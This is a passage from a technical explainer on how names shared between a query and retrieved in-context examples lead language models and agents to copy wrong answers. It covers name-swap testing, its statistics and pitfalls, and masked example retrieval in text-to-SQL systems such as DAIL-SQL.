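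Models can also copy from examples that a retriever did not choose for their similarity. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe an arithmetic problem in which Llama-3-8B used a detail found only in the example, that a jar holds 160 quarters. They looked at 180 errors that the examples had probably caused, mostly on questions that the model usually answered correctly with other examples. The model had clearly copied information from the example in only 17 of these errors, but Yan and colleagues estimate from attention patterns that examples distracted the model in about 60 per cent of cases.

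### Agents that retrieve their own past runs

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for example by writing code or using tools. Many agents store their past runs and retrieve similar ones as examples, so the example pool includes the agent's own work, along with its mistakes.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that queried health records, one that planned a car's path and one that detected network attacks. The more similar a new task was to the retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output, an effect they call "experience-following". This correlation alone does not prove that the agents copied, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. For example, two similar traffic situations may call for nearly the same path.

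Their comparison of storage rules is better evidence. With a fixed pool of correct runs, the driving agent succeeded in 40.5 per cent of cases. This fell to 32.5 per cent when it also stored every new run, good or bad, and rose to 50.9 per cent when it stored only new runs that matched the correct answer. The health-records agent showed the same pattern, with success rates of 16.9, 13.0 and 38.9 per cent under the same three rules. A larger pool offers closer matches, but these help only if the stored runs are good.

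Deleting a bad run may not remove its influence if the agent has drawn a general rule from it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a faulty rule, then derives the same rule again from the result. Their alternative stores only runs and their outcomes, and works out new guidance for each task. It had a higher success rate on new tasks than the other designs they tested.

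Even a stored run that succeeded can mislead an agent when the new task has a different structure. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents solved without stored runs but failed with them. One of the three main causes was memories that looked similar to the task but were structurally irrelevant. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) identified 115 failures caused by memory on software tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three attempts. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage.

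The agent study closest to Keller's case is *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They point out that "heat tin until it melts" and "cool tin until it solidifies" have highly similar embeddings because both are about tin, but the tasks require opposite actions. On one family of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, an existing agent scored −100 with its memory, while an agent without memory solved the tasks. Zhu and colleagues' own system links stored procedures that have opposite actions, such as heating and cooling. When it retrieves one, it also shows the other with a warning not to confuse them. These links raised the system's average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7.

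### Whole-text similarity and shared names

All these studies concern the similarity of whole texts. Similar texts tend to share a topic, wording and sentence structure as well as names, so the results do not show how much a shared name alone contributes to copying. Lyu and colleagues' test used identical reviews, which match in all these ways, so the 73.9 per cent for GPT-J is probably closer to an upper limit for the effect of a shared name than to an estimate of it.

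Names are likely to contribute because induction heads respond to repeated tokens, and names usually recur in exactly the same form. If Keller's prompt contained examples A, B and C, the names would be the most distinctive words that A and B share with the query. A long or unusual name may also consist of several tokens, which makes the match longer.

Other words can produce a match too. Example C shares "sold" with the query, and a model that gives this word enough weight will choose the right label. Copying also doesn't require a shared name. Zhu and colleagues note that a procedure for melting lead can mislead an agent whose task is to freeze tin.

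A model could also answer founder_of without copying a label. It might learn from example A that Keller founded Ostwind and report that relation, even though the query's sentence states a different one. Synonym labels would do little to prevent this, since the model could still work out the label from A's sentence.

Changing A's label to owner_of, but not its sentence, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the answer changes to owner_of, the model is copying the label. If it remains founder_of, the model is probably relying on the sentence or on what it learned in training. Replacing the names in A alone would then show how much either effect depends on the match with the query.

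## Testing a system for dependence on names

A swap test changes a name in the input and measures how often the answer changes with it. A basic version has four steps:

1. Choose queries whose correct answers do not depend on the names in them.
2. Replace a name wherever it occurs with another of the same kind, keeping the grammar intact.
3. Run the system on both versions with the same settings.
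4. Count the queries for which the answer changed.

Changing Keller's name to Moreau gives "Moreau sold her last shares in Ostwind to Brandt," which still describes a former owner. If the system answers founder_of for Keller and former_owner_of for Moreau, its answer depends on the name. When the answer is itself a name, the tester must make the same change in the stored correct answer.

Comparing accuracy alone can miss this dependence. If a swap causes 15 new errors in 200 queries and corrects 15 old ones, accuracy stays the same although 30 answers changed. For this reason, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a study of altered maths problems, sorted problems by how their correctness changed. Some answers also change by chance, because many systems can respond differently to identical input. Running the original version twice gives a baseline for these chance changes. If 3 per cent of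 answers change between identical runs and 10 per cent change after a swap, chance probably explains about 3 of those 10 points.

### Which text to rename

Names can affect an answer through the model's training, a match between the query and an example, or the choice of examples. Renaming different parts of the input helps separate these causes.

| Text renamed | Examples used | Possible causes of a changed answer |
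|---|---|---|
| Query | Retrieved again | Training, a lost match, different examples |
| Query | Same as before | Training, a lost match |
| Examples | Same as before | Training, a lost match |
| Query and examples, with the same replacements | Same as before | Training |

In the last row, every match stays intact. If "Moreau" replaces "Keller" in both the query and example A, the two texts still share a name. If few answers change in this version, but many change when the tester renames only the query and keeps the same examples, losing the match is the likely cause. To test the retriever alone, the tester can use the name-overlap rate described earlier to compare the examples it returns before and after the swap.

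### Name swaps with five fixed examples

In *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023) ran a swap test on prompts with five solved examples, using GPT-J and Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters). The examples stayed the same for every query in a dataset, so the experiment did not involve a retriever.

The queries came from bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning tasks based on short stories; CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers replaced the main person's name in the examples, in the query, or in both. They drew replacements from a list of 4,250 first names and rewrote the whole dataset once for each name they tried.

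Among 200 names, some will produce high or low accuracy by luck. The researchers therefore picked the ten best and ten worst names on one set of questions and measured their effect on another. The table shows Flan-T5-XL's accuracy on the second set, in per cent, with names replaced in both the examples and the query.

| Dataset | Original names | Best names | Worst names |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 12 | 95.5 | 99.0 (+3.5) | 93.0 (−2.5) |
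| bAbI task 14 | 77.5 | 79.5 (+2.0) | 76.6 (−0.9) |
| bAbI task 16 | 53.3 | 61.3 (+8.0) | 55.9 (+2.6) |
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 11.3 (+0.8) | 10.1 (−0.4) |
| CLUTRR | 53.0 | 54.6 (+1.6) | 53.1 (+0.1) |

The figures for the best names come from a majority vote. The model answered each question ten times, once with each name, and the most common answer counted. The figures for the worst names are averages over the individual names. Single names could have larger effects. "Brannon" raised the score on task 16 by 9.5 points, and "Migdalia" lowered the score on task 12 by 4.0 points.

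The second set of questions was necessary. On CLUTRR, the worst names lowered the score by 7.6 points on the questions used to choose them but made almost no difference on the new ones. No name was good on every task. For example, "Sanjeev" was among the worst on task 12 and among the best on task 14.

The effect on GSM8K is small partly because the test changed little of the text. Of the 1,319 questions, 279 contained no name, and the researchers kept a name if its replacement had a different gender. In one prompt they show, only 3.2 per cent of the words changed. An operator who wants to know how strongly names affect a system should therefore report results for the altered queries separately.

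Goodarzi and colleagues tested three properties of the names as possible explanations, but the cause remained unknown. Common names did no better than rare ones, and the number of tokens in a name did not matter. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. On one task, GPT-J's accuracy fell slightly as the prompt's perplexity rose, but this pattern did not hold across datasets.

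### Why the median name is a fairer baseline

On task 16, even the worst replacement names gave better results than the original names. This suggests that the replacement itself had an effect, whichever name the researchers used. The original prompts had different people in different examples, and the researchers replaced all their names with a single one. In a maths prompt, for instance, Jason, Shawn and Michael in the examples and Raymond in the query all became Douglas.

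The swap therefore changed both the name and how often it appeared, so comparing the best name with the original prompt combines the two effects. Goodarzi and colleagues also reported accuracy with the median name, the one ranked in the middle by accuracy. The median-name and best-name prompts repeat their names equally often, so the gap between them reflects the choice of name. The gap between the median name and the original prompt shows the effect of putting one name everywhere.

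When the experiment was repeated with three sets of 200 names, accuracy with the median and best names was similar each time, but accuracy with the worst name varied widely. The median and the spread across many names are therefore better guides for an operator than the single worst result.

Accuracy varied most between names when the researchers replaced them in both the query and the examples, and least when they replaced them only in the examples. They attribute this to the number of words changed. Replacing names in both places also gave the query a name in common with all five examples so, unlike in Keller's prompt, the match could not favour one example over another.

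### Token bias

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie et al., 2024) tested nine models on problems with well-known wording. It defines token bias as a predictable shift in a model's output when words change but the logic does not. Many of the questions involved the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the standard example from psychology, Linda is a bright woman concerned about discrimination. She is more likely to be a bank teller than a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement, but many people think the second is more likely.

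Each prompt contained one solved problem as an example, either the Linda problem or a similar one about a man called Bob, followed by one of 500 new questions. The table shows how many questions each model got wrong with one example but right with the other.

| Model | Wrong only with Bob | Wrong only with Linda |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 |
| Llama-3-70B | 253 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 |
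| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models have a strong bias toward the name "Linda". But the Bob problem also changes the life story and the jobs, and it reverses the options, so the correct answer is first in Linda's problem and second in Bob's. Any of these changes could have caused the errors. A test of the name alone would keep Linda's problem and change only "Linda" and the pronouns.

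Their test of famous names came closer to changing only the name. They took 100 questions about celebrities, such as whether a Taylor Swift tour would begin with a flop, and replaced the celebrity's name with an ordinary one. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got 21 questions wrong only with the celebrity's name and 5 wrong only with the ordinary one. Across all nine models, the celebrity's name significantly increased errors in 13 of 18 tests without examples, but in only 6 of 36 tests with one or three examples. The examples may have made the models less dependent on names, but they may also have left too few errors for the test to detect a difference. With three examples and no instruction to think step by step, GPT-4o's result was the same for both versions of every question.

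### Renaming in relation extraction

Some of the largest falls in accuracy after renaming have been in relation extraction. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* reported falls of 30 to 50 per cent, but it tested models trained for the task rather than prompted models. The F1 score of one of them, LUKE, fell from 72.7 per cent to 45.0 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested something close to a worst case. They replaced the names in a sentence with random ones from Wikipedia, and if the model still gave the right answer, they tried new names, up to 200 times. If each new set of names had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in 200 attempts would be 87 per cent. Their result is useful to someone worried about deliberate attacks, but it does not measure how often an ordinary change of name would cause an error.

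In *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the average effect of renaming entities. Their models had to find the relations between all the entities in a document, even when the two names were in different sentences. The researchers made five renamed copies of each test document, choosing the names at random without checking whether they misled a model. The best model's F1 score fell from 79.3 to 57.0 per cent.

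Most of the new errors were omissions. In a smaller version of that model, recall (the share of true relations that it found) fell from 65.5 to 37.3 per cent, while precision (the share of reported relations that were correct) fell only from 84.6 to 81.5 per cent. An operator who checks only the system's answers would miss most of this loss.

Meng and colleagues also tested two language models with solved examples in their prompts, choosing the example documents at random. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

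| Model | Examples | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 13.66 | 10.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 16.00 | 12.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 28.35 | 21.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 32.41 | 23.08 |

These models are several generations old, and the budget allowed GPT-4 Turbo to be tested on only a fifth of the documents. The results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that the problem was not confined to models trained for one task. Randomly chosen examples probably shared few names with the test documents to begin with, so losing those matches is unlikely to explain much of the drop in performance.

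The new names were also more obscure. A typical entity in the original test documents appeared in 81 relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts, compared with 13 for a typical replacement. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred because the models could no longer use information they had learned about the original entities.

### Model scale and newer models

Larger models do not seem to depend less on names. In a 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues tested how models judge politicians, countries and companies. They used about 1,000 sentence templates for each task and collected about 1.9 billion data points in English, Russian and Chinese. One template described funding claims that collapsed when partners tried to verify them, so the correct label was "not credible".

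For each template, they turned the model's label probabilities into a score that was higher for more favourable labels. They then compared each name's score with the average for all names:

δ(e, s) = (score(e, s) − μₛ) / σₛ

Here e is the entity, s is the template, and μₛ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores across all entities in that template. A name's bias is the average of δ over all the templates. It is near zero if the name makes the label more favourable in some sentences and less favourable in others by similar amounts.

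The average size of the bias was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. It was slightly higher for prompts with examples (0.092) than for those without (0.074). Both differences were small relative to the variation in the data. Because the formula divides by the spread of the model's own scores, a larger value may mean that names shift the scores more consistently rather than further. Unlike a swap test, these figures do not measure the share of answers that would change. The audit covered only models with publicly available weights, which excluded the GPT and Gemini models.

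Other tests from 2026 found that names still affect newer models, but that the effect depends on the task. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) used 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes of insincere politeness. It renamed the characters but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.7 points on average for four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The models answered without extended reasoning, and using it might have reduced the effect.

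Accuracy on school maths problems is less sensitive to names. Using prompts without solved examples, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) found in *MGSM-Pro* that changing names alone did not necessarily reduce accuracy in nine languages. When they also added an irrelevant sentence, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.5 to 79.5 per cent, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 90.2 to 88.4. Changing only the numbers reduced accuracy more, to 75.9 and 86.2 per cent respectively.

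Names have a much larger effect when the model already knows something about them. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave AI agents biological data altered to support a different answer from the original. Agents using Claude models followed the altered data in 54 per cent of cases when the genes had their real names and in 93 per cent when the names were hidden. For agents using GPT-5.6 models, the share rose from 48 to 89 per cent. The test used only ten tasks, but the change was large for both families of models.

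All these tests changed which names appeared but did not vary whether the query and a retrieved example shared a name, so they provide little evidence about copying from a matching example.

### Isolating the effect of a shared name

To isolate that effect, a tester can supply the examples directly and vary their names and structure independently. Each query then runs with four versions of one example. For Keller's sale of her shares in Ostwind, they could be:

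| | Same structure as the query | Different structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Same names** | Keller gave up a stake in Ostwind (former_owner_of) | Keller founded Ostwind (founder_of) |
| **Different names** | Osei gave up a stake in Lumen (former_owner_of) | Osei founded Lumen (founder_of) |

Within each column, only the names differ. The example's position and the rest of the prompt stay fixed, and any other examples contain none of these names. Half of the queries should be about Keller and Ostwind and half about Osei and Lumen, so that each pair of names matches the query equally often and the effects of particular names cancel out.

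If the model tends to copy from an example with the same names, shared names should increase errors when the structure differs and have little effect, or even reduce errors, when it is the same. If they increase errors in both columns, repeated names may simply confuse the model. If the names make no difference but the model does worse with founder_of examples, it is following the example for some other reason.

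Suppose that a tester runs 200 queries with examples of a different structure and gets these invented results:

| | Correct with different names | Wrong with different names |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with the same names** | 148 | 8 |
| **Wrong with the same names** | 24 | 20 |

The model gets 44 queries (22 per cent) wrong when the names are shared and 28 (14 per cent) wrong when they differ, so sharing names raises the error rate by 8 percentage points.

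McNemar's test, which Jiang and colleagues also used, estimates whether such a difference could easily be due to chance. It uses only the 32 queries with different outcomes in the two versions. If shared names made no difference, about half of these would fail only with the same names and half only with different names. The actual numbers are b = 24 and c = 8, which give

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8.0

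If shared names had no effect, a statistic of at least 8.0 would occur about 0.5 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.005). An exact calculation, which is more reliable when few results differ, gives p ≈ 0.007. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in errors is about 2.6 to 13.4 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The statistic depends on the total number of changed results as well as the difference between b and c. If 100 queries had failed only with the same names and 84 only with different ones, errors would still have risen by 8 points. But the statistic would be only 1.4 (p ≈ 0.24), because so many results changed in both directions.

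Suppose that in the other column, where the structure is the same, the error rate is 5 per cent with the same names and 6 per cent with different ones. Shared names then reduce errors by 1 point in that column and increase them by 8 where the structure differs. The 9-point difference between these effects measures how much the harm from a shared name depends on the wrong structure. The tester should also check whether most of the 24 new errors repeat the example's label. If they do, copying is a better explanation than general confusion.

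The tester chose the examples, so this experiment does not measure how often the problem occurs in normal use. If the retriever returns an example with the same names and the wrong structure for 30 per cent of real queries, an 8-point effect would add about 2.4 points to the overall error rate. This estimate assumes that those queries are like the ones in the test and that other examples in the prompt do not change the effect.

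McNemar's test also assumes that queries are independent. Ten renamed versions of one query are not, because they are all easy or hard for the same reasons. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found this problem in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a benchmark with 50 versions of each of 100 maths questions, each version with new names and numbers. The original study reported that all 25 of its models did worse on the new versions. When Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of them and grouped the versions by question, only 8 showed a statistically significant change.

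### Faults that spoil the test

Some apparent name effects occur because the swap changes something besides the names. In *GSM-Symbolic*, the new questions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. Controlling for the size of the numbers removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases.

Famous names cause a similar problem. Replacing "Microsoft" with "Lumen" removes any associations the model learned about Microsoft in training, as well as any match with an example. A test of matching should use names that are about equally obscure, preferably invented ones. Famous names belong in a separate test of associations learned in training.

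A careless swap can also break the grammar or change the meaning. If "Peter" replaces "Keller" in "Keller sold her last shares", the sentence may imply that Peter sold someone else's shares, and a different answer from the model could then be correct. Goodarzi and colleagues avoided this by using replacement names of the same gender, but their software for finding names sometimes shortened them, for example from "TreQuan" to "TreQ". Different forms of one name also need matching replacements. Meng and colleagues changed "Sony Music" to "Matador Records" and "Sony" to "Matador", so that readers could still tell that both referred to one company.

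Sometimes the answer depends on information in a name. A record company's name cannot safely replace a bank's if the question is which label released a song. Removing names is riskier still. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini's score on one benchmark fell from 0.80 to 0.32 when the researchers anonymised the input. This drop could reflect missing information as well as bias, so a swap test should leave out questions that need the original names.

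Flawed grading can also make a model seem to depend on names. *ALIAS* (2026) tested models on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how software should behave. Renaming reduced the share of correct answers from Claude Opus 4.8 by about a third. Most of this fall, which looked like evidence that the model had memorised published solutions, came from 78 tasks in which the grader required random new names that the instructions did not mention. On the 33 tasks whose instructions stated every name, the fall was 7.3 points and not statistically significant.

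Several checks can catch these faults before the test begins. One is to reverse the replacements, which should restore the original text exactly. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* used this check and also had two other language models compare the meaning of the original and renamed versions without seeing the correct answers. It excluded 17 questions that depended on the names or that the checks could not resolve. For a small test, a person can check the replacements by answering a sample of the renamed queries without seeing the originals.

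## Masking names before the search

If shared names push the wrong examples up the ranking, one remedy is to mask them during retrieval. Masked search replaces the names and values in the query and the stored questions with neutral tokens, then ranks the examples by the similarity of the masked texts. It requires no training and no change to the language model.

### How masked search works

The procedure has five steps. The first two happen once, when the operator prepares the pool, and the others happen for every query.

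1. Find the names and values in each stored question and replace them with tokens that give their type, such as PERSON, COMPANY or DATE.
2. Embed the masked questions and store each embedding with its original example.
3. When a query arrives, mask and embed it in the same way.
4. Rank the stored questions by their similarity to the masked query and take the best k.
5. Put the original examples in the prompt, followed by the original query.

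The model still sees all the names because of the last step. In the earlier notation, the answer changes from M(R(q), q) to M(R(q′), q), where q′ is the masked query, so only the choice of examples is different. The model's associations from training are as strong as before, and it can still copy from an example with the same names if the search returns one.

Keller's query becomes "PERSON sold her last shares in COMPANY to PERSON". The similarities in the table are again invented.

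| Example | Masked sentence | Label | Plain similarity | Masked similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PERSON founded COMPANY in DATE | founder_of | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| B | PERSON runs COMPANY from PLACE | chief_executive_of | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| C | PERSON sold his stake in COMPANY to a rival | former_owner_of | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| D | PERSON bought a tenth of COMPANY | owner_of | 0.60 | 0.68 |

With k = 2, the retriever now returns C and D instead of A and B. Example D still has the wrong label, but C has the right one. If the system sorts examples by ascending similarity, C comes directly before the query, so a model that copies the label of the closest example will copy former_owner_of.

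Masking has an even more direct effect on word-matching search. In the pool of 10,000 examples described earlier, "Ostwind" had a weight of 7.71 because only four examples contained it. After masking, if every example mentions a person and a company, the tokens PERSON and COMPANY have a weight of almost zero. Example A's score falls from 14.41 to 0.51, which comes from the word "in", and Example B's falls from 13.90 to about zero. Example C keeps its score of 3.73 and now ranks first.

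### DAIL-SQL

Most of the evidence on masked search comes from text-to-SQL, the task of translating ordinary-language questions into SQL database queries. *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAIL-SQL, which took first place on the leaderboard of Spider, a standard benchmark. Spider covers about 200 databases, and the database behind a test question never appears in the example pool. Stored examples can still help, because "How many authors are there?" and "How many farms are there?" need the same kind of query.

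DAIL-SQL chooses its examples as follows:

1. It matches the words of each question against the relevant database, then replaces table and column names with one token and values with another.
2. It ranks the stored questions by the cosine similarity of their masked embeddings to that of the new question.
3. A preliminary model writes a draft SQL query for the new question.
4. DAIL-SQL reduces the draft and every stored query to a skeleton, which keeps the SQL keywords and drops the names and values.
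5. It moves examples whose skeletons closely match the draft's to the front, keeping the order from step 2 within each group, and takes the first k.

The prompt then shows the original questions and queries. DAIL-SQL compares skeletons by Jaccard similarity, the number of keywords two skeletons share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose the question is "How many heads of the departments are older than 56?" and the draft contains SELECT, COUNT, FROM and WHERE. A stored query that counts professors with a doctorate has the same four keywords and scores 1. One that counts students in each subject has GROUP BY instead of WHERE, so it shares three of five keywords and scores 0.6.

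The threshold in the main experiments was 0.9. Two skeletons with fewer than ten distinct keywords between them can reach it only if their keywords are identical, so the rule is strict for simple queries. If too few examples pass, the other examples with the highest masked similarity fill the remaining places.

Gao and colleagues tested each part of this method on Spider's 1,034 development questions. The table shows GPT-4's results with five examples. Execution accuracy is the percentage of generated queries that return the correct result.

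| How the examples were chosen | Average skeleton similarity to the correct query | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 79.5 |
| Plain question similarity | 0.61 | 79.9 |
| Masked question similarity | 0.77 | 82.0 |
| Masked similarity and draft query (DAIL-SQL) | 0.94 | 82.4 |
| Masked similarity and correct query | 0.97 | 84.4 |

Choosing examples by plain similarity was barely better than choosing them at random. Masking brought in examples with more suitable structures, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Adding the draft query improved the structural match considerably, but accuracy rose by only another 0.4 points. The last row shows what a perfect draft would achieve, although a real system cannot use the correct query to choose its examples. Wrong drafts probably occur mostly on hard questions, where misleading examples do the most damage.

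### Plain and masked search compared

Mai, Tal and Mohamed ran the same comparison on three other models, with eight examples in the prompt (*Learning Metadata-Agnostic Representations for Text-to-SQL In-Context Example Selection*, 2024). The table combines their results with those of Gao and colleagues. All figures are execution accuracy, in per cent, on the Spider development questions.

| Model | Examples | Plain similarity | Masked similarity | Difference |
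|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 79.9 | 82.0 | +2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 75.1 | 77.9 | +2.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 73.2 | 78.6 | +5.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | 3 | 47.1 | 52.3 | +5.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 8 | 73.5 | 75.3 | +1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 77.7 | 77.3 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 81.5 | 81.8 | +0.3 |

A difference of 2 points is only about 21 questions, so no single row is conclusive. But masked search scored higher in all 11 of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, which included prompts with one and three examples. Mai and colleagues found gains of 2.9 points for Claude, 0.8 for Mistral and 1.9 for Llama on Spider's separate set of 2,147 test questions.

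Mai and colleagues also scored the queries more leniently, accepting those with extra or reordered columns. With this scoring, masked search was 0.2 to 0.4 points worse on the development questions and 0.2 to 2.3 points better on the test questions. Some of the benefit of examples with a similar structure may therefore come from showing the model exactly which columns to return.

One test question shows both a strength and a limit of masking. "What are the different conference names?" requires a list without duplicates. Plain search returned questions about universities and their "primary conference", but the queries for those questions sorted or joined tables. Masked search returned "What are the different product sizes?", which needs the same kind of query as the test question. It also returned a question about the number of wines for different grapes, which needs a count for each group.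 Even with names masked, the retriever can still match on other shared words, such as "different", and return examples that need another kind of query.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of proper names, because the maskers also removed table and column names, many of which are ordinary nouns such as "conference". Masking also has an advantage on Spider because the pool contains no questions about the same database as the test question, so a shared name usually refers to something else. In a company's own records, however, two questions about Ostwind concern the same company.

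### Masked search in 2026

Recent systems still mask questions, but usually combine masking with other steps. *CBR-to-SQL* (Nguyen, Moen and Marttinen, 2026) masks questions about hospital records, where the example pool and the new questions concern the same database. A language model finds the names in a question, looks them up in a table of values from that database, and replaces each one with the table and column where it belongs. Both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" become the tag for a diagnosis title.

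The system retrieves five examples by masked similarity and writes a draft query. It then looks up the names in the original question again and inserts the correct values into the draft. Unlike DAIL-SQL, it shows the model the masked versions of the examples. The table compares its execution accuracy (%) with that of plain search. Both systems used GPT-4o.

| Benchmark and pool | Plain search | CBR-to-SQL |
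|---|---|---|
| MIMICSQL, 8,000 examples | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| MIMICSQL, 774 examples | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| EHRSQL, 5,124 examples | 81.8 | 89.5 |
| EHRSQL, about 500 examples | 71.8 | 83.7 |

Masking accounts for little of the gain on MIMICSQL with the full pool of examples. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the masked search with a plain one but kept the final correction of names, accuracy fell only from 89.4 to 88.9 per cent, or about five of the 1,000 test questions. When they removed the correction instead, accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent. With thousands of examples about the same database, plain search can often find one with both the right names and the right structure. Masking may help more when the pool is small, but they did not test its effect separately in that case.

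On MIMICSQL, the whole method also used more tokens than plain search (an average of 5,399 per question, compared with 2,252) and took longer (2.6 seconds, compared with 1.7).

Spaeh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning*, used masking for a different purpose, to suggest a similar question when an agent cannot answer the user's. A language model first turns the user's question into a template, replacing "September 2021", for example, with a token for a time span. The system then retrieves up to five templates that the agent could answer and five that it could not, and writes a new question based on them. On three agents that handled invoices and orders, this produced more answerable suggestions than a fixed set of examples did. The experiment had no version that searched unmasked questions, so how much the templates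 contributed is unknown.

DAIL-SQL has now fallen behind newer designs. *MEM-SQL* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna, using the researchers' benchmark, HARE, which contains 1,600 requests that reuse all or part of 823 earlier queries on the same databases. Average accuracy was 37.1 per cent without the earlier queries, 44.3 per cent with DAIL-SQL and 50.0 per cent with their system, MEM-SQL, which stores whole query templates, smaller query parts and the meanings of database columns.

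About half of MEM-SQL's lead over DAIL-SQL came from when each system read the database's list of tables and columns. DAIL-SQL read it for every request, while MEM-SQL read it only when the stored material seemed insufficient. When Wang and colleagues gave DAIL-SQL the same policy as MEM-SQL, its average rose to 47.1 per cent. A-MEM, a general-purpose agent memory without a masking step, reached 50.0 per cent under that policy and beat DAIL-SQL on all six models. A-MEM and DAIL-SQL differ in many other ways, but the result gives no reason to think that masking is essential when the pool and the queries share a database.

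### Choosing what to mask

**Rules or a language model.** DAIL-SQL finds names by matching words against the database, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time. This works well if the operator has a complete list of names, such as a customer register, and users spell them correctly. *MCS-SQL* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead gives GPT-4 the question and a description of the database and asks it to replace the names and values. A language model can recognise abbreviations and misspellings that are not on any list, but the extra model call delays every query. Spaeh and colleagues reduced the delay by asking the model only to list the names and their types, without rewriting the sentence.

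Mai and colleagues replaced everything they masked with the same token, while CBR-to-SQL uses a separate tag for each database column. Entity types often help determine the answer, as Peng and colleagues found in relation extraction. With a single token, "Keller joined Ostwind" and "Ostwind joined Lumen" would look the same, although the first is about employment and the second about two companies. With very specific tags, the retriever may favour examples that share a rare tag, just as it favoured those that shared a rare name. None of these studies compared single and typed tokens with everything else unchanged, so an operator should test both.

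DAIL-SQL removes domain words such as "authors" and "farms" from Spider questions, where they reveal little about the query's structure. In Keller's query, "shares" is also a domain word, but it helps show that the sentence is about ownership. Removing "sold" would be worse because it determines the label. A cautious operator can start by masking proper names, dates and amounts, then mask ordinary nouns only if this improves results on labelled queries.

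### Missed names and over-masking

If the masker recognises "Keller" but misses "Ostwind", the original problem can return because examples A and B still share a rare word with the query. Swapping names can reveal such errors without running the model that answers the query. Changing "Keller" to "Moreau" should leave the masked query unchanged, so the search should return the same examples in the same order. If the list changes, the masker has missed one of the two names or given them different types.

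An operator can also list the words left in the masked pool from rarest to most common. Missed names will usually appear near the top, along with typing errors and unusual terms. The operator can also compare the name-overlap rate before and after masking, using the original texts to calculate it both times. If the rate barely falls, either the masker is missing names or the examples with the same names also have similar wording.

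Some values do not look like names. In one MIMICSQL question, "replaced" referred to a route by which patients received a drug, but CBR-to-SQL treated it as an ordinary word, so it never looked up the stored value, "REPLACE". In another question, it split one long diagnosis into two and wrote a SQL condition for each. Giving a name the wrong type may do less harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the masker tags diabetes as a procedure, a question about the oldest patients with diabetes can still match one about the oldest patients with another disease.

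Over-masking makes different queries look the same. The answer to the query about Keller and Ostwind is former_owner_of, but a query about Brandt and Ostwind based on the same sentence would have the answer owner_of. Both become "PERSON sold her last shares in COMPANY to PERSON", so the retriever cannot tell them apart. Marking the two entities in question with tokens such as FIRST-PERSON and FIRST-COMPANY would preserve the difference.

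An operator can find such cases by listing examples with identical masked texts but different labels. If 40 of 1,000 examples are on the list, the masked text does not determine the label for at least some of that 4 per cent. Label errors can produce the same pattern. Spaeh and colleagues found that nearly identical questions sometimes had different outcomes because the agent had made a mistake, so their system groups similar templates and uses the majority outcome. A majority vote would be wrong for Keller and Brandt, since both labels are correct. Reading a sample of the conflicts can therefore help the operator decide how to resolve them.

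### When a shared name is useful

The main objection to masking is that in some tasks the system needs to match the name. One such task is named-entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and labelling their types. A stored sentence that labels "Ostwind" as a company would be a good example for a new sentence that contains the same name. A masker that replaces "Ostwind" with COMPANY has already done the task, so any mistake it makes will affect the search.

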